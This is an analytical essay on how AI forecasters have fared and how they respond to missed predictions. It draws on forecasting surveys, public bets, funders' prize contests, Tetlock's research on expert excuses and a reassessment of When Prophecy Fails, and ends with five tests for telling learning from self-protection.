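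AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI had dropped the category, which is a risk for any forecast that relies on a company's own ratings.

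Many people hoped that such surveys would show whether to believe forecasters with short timelines or those with long ones. On the 2025 benchmarks, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected them later had a mean of 0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time, so the benchmarks did not vindicate either group.

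The two groups' timelines also weren't very different. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected them in the 2030s. Few respondents thought AGI was 50 years away, so the survey provides little evidence about how well people with that view forecast.

Even a better sample might not settle the matter, because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Their AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of how close it is. If both predict the same score, the result can't favour either of them. Questions about revenue, employment or economic growth should distinguish their views better.

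### Sceptics on the record

Taylor Lunt, a programmer who thought AI 2027 was far too fast, published *My AI Predictions for 2027* so he could claim credit if he turned out to be right. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI won't outperform most coders or AI researchers, or meaningfully improve itself. He also expects widespread agreement that language models are reaching a plateau. His reason is that they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at making the unconscious connections behind jokes and discoveries.

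Lunt was fair to submit to the same test as the people he criticises, but he gave no probabilities, and some of his predictions, such as "Nothing particularly scary happens", are impossible to score. Others already look doubtful. He predicted that AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident, but by August 2026 it had found mathematical results good enough for a top journal. METR's report on Anthropic also counts against his claim about self-improvement.

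Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, because AI 2027 had been roughly his 80th-percentile scenario for speed. He disagreed about jokes, which he thought AI might already be able to write. Kokotajlo then asked Lunt by what year he thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder. Lunt said 2050, but called the date so uncertain that it was essentially worthless.

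Lunt and Lifland differ much more about the 2030s and 2040s than about 2027. Suppose Lunt gives a scenario as fast as AI 2027 a 2% chance and Lifland gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence will favour Lunt by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.98/0.80), so he shouldn't expect Lifland to abandon his views.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, bet the AI sceptic Gary Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, ranging from understanding a film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, whereas Marcus will give $2,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair to him. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of them.

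Taylor reviews other people's predictions every year. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that she evaluated, nine overestimated AI, although one of those was close. Only Marcus's was simply correct. Taylor herself had underestimated AI in a prediction about whether it could solve a particular word puzzle.

The AI Digest survey covered the same year and found no such pattern of overestimation, probably because it collected predictions differently. AI Digest asked everyone the same questions, whereas Taylor picked out notable predictions, and she points out that people who make bold claims about next year are likely to be those who expect a lot from AI. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, for example, attracts more attention than an unknown person's guess about a coding test. A review like Taylor's is useful for checking famous people's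 predictions, but it is a poor way to find out whether forecasters in general expect too much.

A forecast's score also depends on the grader's judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", because she didn't think the number of lines was relevant. A grader who counted lines at an AI company might have scored the forecast more favourably.

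### Paying people to disagree

Funders have also offered money for criticism of their views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published several of its probability estimates and invited arguments that would change them. It gave a 15% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control. An argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund's staff would judge the entries, but superforecasters would check whether the staff had overlooked a deserving one.

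To go from 15% to 7%, the fund's staff would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1, only slightly stronger than the evidence the Olympiad result gave for choosing between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. The difficulty was that the same people had to admit they were wrong and decide whether to pay. But the fund had published its starting numbers, so outsiders could at least have seen whether they changed. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and nobody won the prizes.

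Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, with its own staff as judges, and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of the winners argued for lower estimates of AI risk or later dates for advanced AI, so the funder was at least willing to pay critics who thought it was too worried. Quintin Pope shared the top prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control. Alex Bates won a smaller prize for an essay on why averages can exaggerate AI risk.

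The other top prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who applied the logic of Caplan's bet to the whole economy. People who expect to be dead or very rich within 30 years have little reason to save, so if investors expected AGI that soon, borrowers would have to pay much higher interest rates. Rates were low, so investors apparently didn't expect it. This is good evidence of what investors believed, but they could be wrong, as the forecasters were about the AI companies' revenue.

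Open Philanthropy said its judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and its announcement gave no probabilities from before and after the contest. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the contest, with its $225,000 in prizes, changed the funder's mind. The AI Futures Project's two $500 payments to critics of its timelines model had more visible results, because the critics had found errors that anyone could check in the code.

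## Do the responses to missed predictions show learning or self-protection?

In the 1980s, Tetlock watched American political advisers explain away their wrong predictions. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse embarrassed both sides, but both found excuses. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people go on believing the same thing whatever happens.

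Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) catalogues the excuses experts gave for failed predictions. Some said that only the timing was off, and others that the event almost happened or that an outside shock had prevented it. Some said they had made the right mistake, because erring the other way would have been worse. Experts often claimed a near miss, but according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog, almost none allowed the same excuse to rivals whose predictions had narrowly failed. By the end of the study, experts who had started out confident in their skill sounded as if they doubted that anyone could forecast politics.

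Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem required, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book. If an expert says in advance that an event is three times as likely under her rivals' theory as under her own, and the event happens, she should triple her odds on their theory. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, came closer to this standard than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea.

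The hedgehogs, who made these excuses, were also the worst forecasters. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives their accuracy score as −0.025, below the −0.01 that random guessing would have earned. Tetlock rescored the forecasts in ways that should have helped hedgehogs who had come close or had erred on the safe side, but no adjustment closed the gap. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied the same year, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or a later symposium.

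Two smaller findings in the book are that better-known experts made slightly worse forecasts, and that people with extreme views about humanity's prospects, whether gloomy or cheerful, did somewhat worse than moderates. Both effects were weak, so they give readers only a slight reason to distrust a famous pessimist or optimist about AI.

### When is an excuse a good one?

A forecaster can fairly say that only the timing was off if she spread her probability over many years and the trends she relied on are continuing, even though poor forecasters often use the same excuse. But the excuse becomes less credible each time she uses it. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years and repeats this forecast whenever three years pass without it, while a sceptic always says 5%. The evidence favours the sceptic by 1.9 to 1 (0.95/0.50) after one failure, 3.6 to 1 after two, and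 6.9 to 1 after three.

People who expected slow progress can also blame timing. The MATH score that proved the Hypermind forecast for 2022 wrong was published on the last day that counted. But Google's model would have existed even if the company had published later, so the timing doesn't excuse the forecasters' underestimate of how fast AI was improving.

Near misses deserve some credit, as long as the same rule applies to everyone. Winston Churchill insisted that his disastrous Gallipoli campaign had almost worked, and some historians agree. Tetlock used such cases to argue that reputations for political genius owe a lot to luck, since Stalin escaped much of the blame for his blunders by winning the war. Anyone who accepts Churchill's excuse should therefore also mark down people who were nearly wrong. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems won gold with exactly the minimum score.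 The result favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, but Christiano can say he was almost right, as Yudkowsky could have if the systems had lost one more mark.

An outside shock is a good excuse if the forecaster named it in advance. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a government ban on large training runs would excuse a miss. A forecaster who states no conditions should include the risk of shocks in her probability. If there is a 30% chance that a war or a ban will stop AI progress before her deadline, she shouldn't put the probability of AGI by then above 70%, even if she thinks it would otherwise be certain. Shocks can also make a forecaster look good. If nobody could have foreseen the rush of investment after ChatGPT, the people who expected slow progress are partly excused, and some of those who expected fast progress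 were lucky.

"It was the right mistake" can justify a decision but not an exaggerated probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $20 billion. To minimise expected cost, a government should take the precaution if the chance of disaster is above 5%. An adviser who says 10% and recommends the precaution has nothing to apologise for if no disaster comes. But if she believed 10% and announced 50% to make sure the government listened, she misled people, and that should count against her record.

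### The flying saucers that never came

Headlines about a postponed end of the world, like those of January 2026, may lead readers to compare AI forecasters with religious groups that set a date for the apocalypse. The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The group followed Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe her.

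No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message: the flood had been called off because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, the followers had avoided publicity until then, but now they called the newspapers themselves. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, find it painful to admit that it was false, so they keep it and try to convert others for reassurance.

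Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses the researchers' recently unsealed notes to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had recruited eagerly all along. Martin said that aliens had told her in the spring to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. The group broke up soon after the prediction failed. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

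The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out, and came back announcing that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after he returned.

Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find what Festinger had described. A Pentecostal group didn't try harder to win converts after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group lost members and conviction, and the Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less. Kelly also thinks that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival, but two of those groups had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and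 nobody can verify what happened to another.

Not everyone fully accepts Kelly's paper. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) notes that Ryan Whalen, who covered the paper for the news site The Debrief, thought it exposed clear ethical breaches but found disagreement about how much else it overturned. In a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter who claimed no expertise suspected Kelly of exaggerating the difference between the book and the facts.

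Kelly's own evidence is consistent with a quieter kind of self-protection. Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it also saves the prophecy by changing what it meant. Martin and the Laugheads went on studying messages from aliens for years. They gave up the date but kept the beliefs that had produced it. Tetlock's experts behaved more like this than like the frantic recruiters in Festinger's book.

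The AI forecasters in these communities differ from Martin's group in several ways. They give reasons that strangers can check, and some have moved their dates earlier as well as later. Many also publish a probability distribution over dates. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance that the event will happen by a certain date and it doesn't, the result favours a sceptic who said 1% by 99 to 1. If she said 30%, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1. A distribution is the more honest way to state an uncertain belief, but it also means that no single missed date will force her to admit she was wrong. She has to keep track of many small pieces of evidence against her forecast, which is easy to neglect.

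Some of the social pressure may be similar. In the notes that Kelly quotes, Laughead told Riecken on the night the saucers failed to arrive that he had given up almost everything for his beliefs and couldn't "afford to doubt". Riecken had asked him for reassurance, so the speech is poor evidence of what he would have said unprompted. Still, people who have changed careers or founded an organisation because they expect AGI soon would also have a lot to lose by doubting it.

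### A community that forecasts, funds and hires

Sociologists would look for this pressure in how a community is organised. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

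The opening example is a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI on web forums. She takes a job building language models, reads safety papers in her spare time, and then realises that the community that influenced these choices also influences what industry and governments think about AI. If the forecasts that first persuaded her fail, she will probably hear about it from friends and colleagues who made the same choices.

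*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks groupthink. It recommends requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. The AI Futures Project had already shared its timelines model publicly, which allowed an outsider to find the bugs.

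Other research confirms that the field is rather closed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped over 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms, mostly collaborate within their own field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, counts about 115 organisations in the safety field, including funders, policy institutes and training programmes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's problems by building these institutions outside universities, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

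Close ties and shared funding don't make a forecast wrong. The experts in FRI's tournament had closer ties to EA than the superforecasters did, but did better on the AI questions that had resolved by 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement's ideas to a second wave of eugenics. A movement's history may help explain which harms its members study or neglect, but it doesn't help predict whether AI will automate coding by 2028.

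Selection is a better reason to discount the community's agreement. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 100 of them conclude that an AI catastrophe is likely. Half of those 100 go to work on preventing one, along with 5% of the other 900. The field then has 95 workers, and 53% of them think a catastrophe is likely, although only 10% of the people who studied the arguments do. This can happen even if nobody lies or reasons badly. The 855 unconvinced people who found other work also have little reason to write down their objections, so a newcomer who reads everything available will mostly read work by people who think a catastrophe is likely.

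### Who profits from which forecast?

Jessica Taylor argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) that people have reasons to exaggerate how near AGI is, since such predictions attract funding. She was particularly suspicious of organisations that expect AGI within 20 years but say they must keep their reasons secret, because nobody can check such a claim. She applied the word "scam" to people who sincerely believe their own biased reasoning as well as to liars. Scott Alexander thought this use of the word was unfair.

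Alexander accepted that businesses are biased towards early dates, but he didn't think this mattered much to people who had never taken their dates from businesses. He also objected to listing only one side's biases. Few people would be convinced by someone who called the Democratic Party a scam because its supporters have biased reasons for liking it, but never asked whether Republicans do too.

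Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than companies to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because worried people come to them for guidance. The commenter added that AI may really be that dangerous.

Alexander's demand for symmetry seems right, because many people on the other side have incentives too. A well-known sceptic has readers who want to hear that AI is overhyped. An AI company benefits from short timelines when it is raising money, and from a low estimate of the danger when a government is considering regulation. In 2025 three Epoch AI employees left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. One effective altruist complained that people less worried about AI had used what they learned at a forecasting organisation to profit from the AI boom.

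These incentives make a statement less informative, but they don't make it worthless. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near, so it is some evidence that AGI is near. If a sceptic would say that progress had stalled whatever happened, her statement is not evidence that it has. A reader who can check the reasons behind a statement doesn't have to guess at the speaker's motives.

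### Five tests

Readers can't observe whether a forecaster privately wants to learn, but they can see what she does before and after a miss. Five questions help to separate learning from self-protection, and they apply equally to people who expect too much of AI and people who expect too little:

1. Did she say beforehand what would count as losing? If she didn't, every excuse in Tetlock's catalogue is open to her.
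2. Do her revisions go both ways?
3. Does the size of a revision match how surprising the news was?
4. Who does the scoring?
5. Does being wrong cost her anything?

An honest forecaster may revise her dates in one direction more often than the other, but if she expects her probability for an event to rise on average, she should raise it now. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, and sees a 10% chance that a breakthrough in the next year will raise this to 85%. If there is no breakthrough, she should lower it to 35% (0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 35 = 40). She will therefore usually make small revisions towards later dates, and occasionally a large one towards an earlier date.

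When Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, she roughly tripled the odds (from 15:85 to 35:65). If she had kept the same definition, tripling the odds would have required evidence about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. But her main reason was that she had lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative AI, so much of the revision came from changing the question.

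The table applies the tests to five forecasters or groups. A blank means that the answer isn't known.

| | Losing conditions set beforehand? | Revisions both ways? | Size matches surprise? | Who scores? | Does error cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes for his bets; he gives no firm date for doom | P(doom) rose from about 50% to above 99% | Needs 99-to-1 evidence, which many other researchers didn't see | Christiano confirmed the Olympiad result | He must repay Caplan double, plus inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030 |
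| Open Philanthropy | Cotra defined transformative AI by economic growth | Cotra's date moved earlier and Carlsmith's risk estimate rose | Cotra moved ten years, mainly by lowering her threshold | Outsiders compared Cotra's inputs with later data | |
| AI 2027 authors | Dated figures, but without probabilities | Later during 2025, earlier during 2026 | Lifland moved about three years, mainly on one METR report | The team grades itself; outsiders checked its code | The team paid two critics $500 each |
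| Tournament superforecasters | Yes for short-term questions; nobody can score extinction | | Most of the few participants FRI asked again in May 2023 hadn't moved | FRI | Less accurate forecasters missed out on prizes |
| Gary Marcus | Yes, ten tasks by the end of 2027 | | | Taylor judged his 2025 prediction correct | He gives $2,000 to charity if he loses to Brundage |

The AI 2027 team has the clearest record of revising its forecasts in both directions. It moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is roughly what one would expect from an honest forecaster, although one report seems to have shifted Lifland's forecast a long way. The team has also admitted mistakes unrelated to the model. Kokotajlo, for example, has said that of his three favourite titles for the scenario, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the one they used. The scoring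 is the weakest point, because the team chooses which of its own predictions to count.

Open Philanthropy made two revisions, both towards greater alarm. This is weak evidence of bias, since two coin flips match half the time. A friend of Cotra's has argued that critics claim too much credit for forecasting better than she did. Few groups had published probabilities much higher than hers for the years before 2036. Some people with short timelines had put substantial probability on AGI arriving by now, and its absence counts against their forecasts.

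When news that hadn't surprised Yudkowsky led Metaculus to move its forecast date for AGI about five years closer, he asked what the site would forecast in three years' time. After Metaculus revised the date again, he claimed this as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". A critic replied that most Metaculus users would also have expected the date to move that far at some point in three years. If so, the result didn't show that his judgement was better than theirs. One of his defenders agreed that he deserved no public credit, because he hadn't said beforehand how wrong he thought the date was, but saw nothing odd in thinking that Metaculus could be wrong.

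Marcus's two blank entries shouldn't count against him. A forecaster who publishes every change of mind gives critics more to attack than one who publishes a few bold claims, so a fuller row is partly a sign of openness. For the same reason, his single correct prediction for 2025 is little evidence of how he would respond to a clear miss.

It is hardest to judge how much these forecasters lose by being wrong, because for most of them that loss is small compared with what they gain or lose in reputation and funding. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an EA Forum post, predicts a financial crash far larger than the collapse of FTX and expresses the hope that it will lead effective altruists to similar soul-searching. But the writer doesn't expect their funding to dry up. A crash would also be easy to explain away, since share prices can fall while AI keeps improving.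 Effective altruists who want to learn from a crash should write down now what they would conclude from it.
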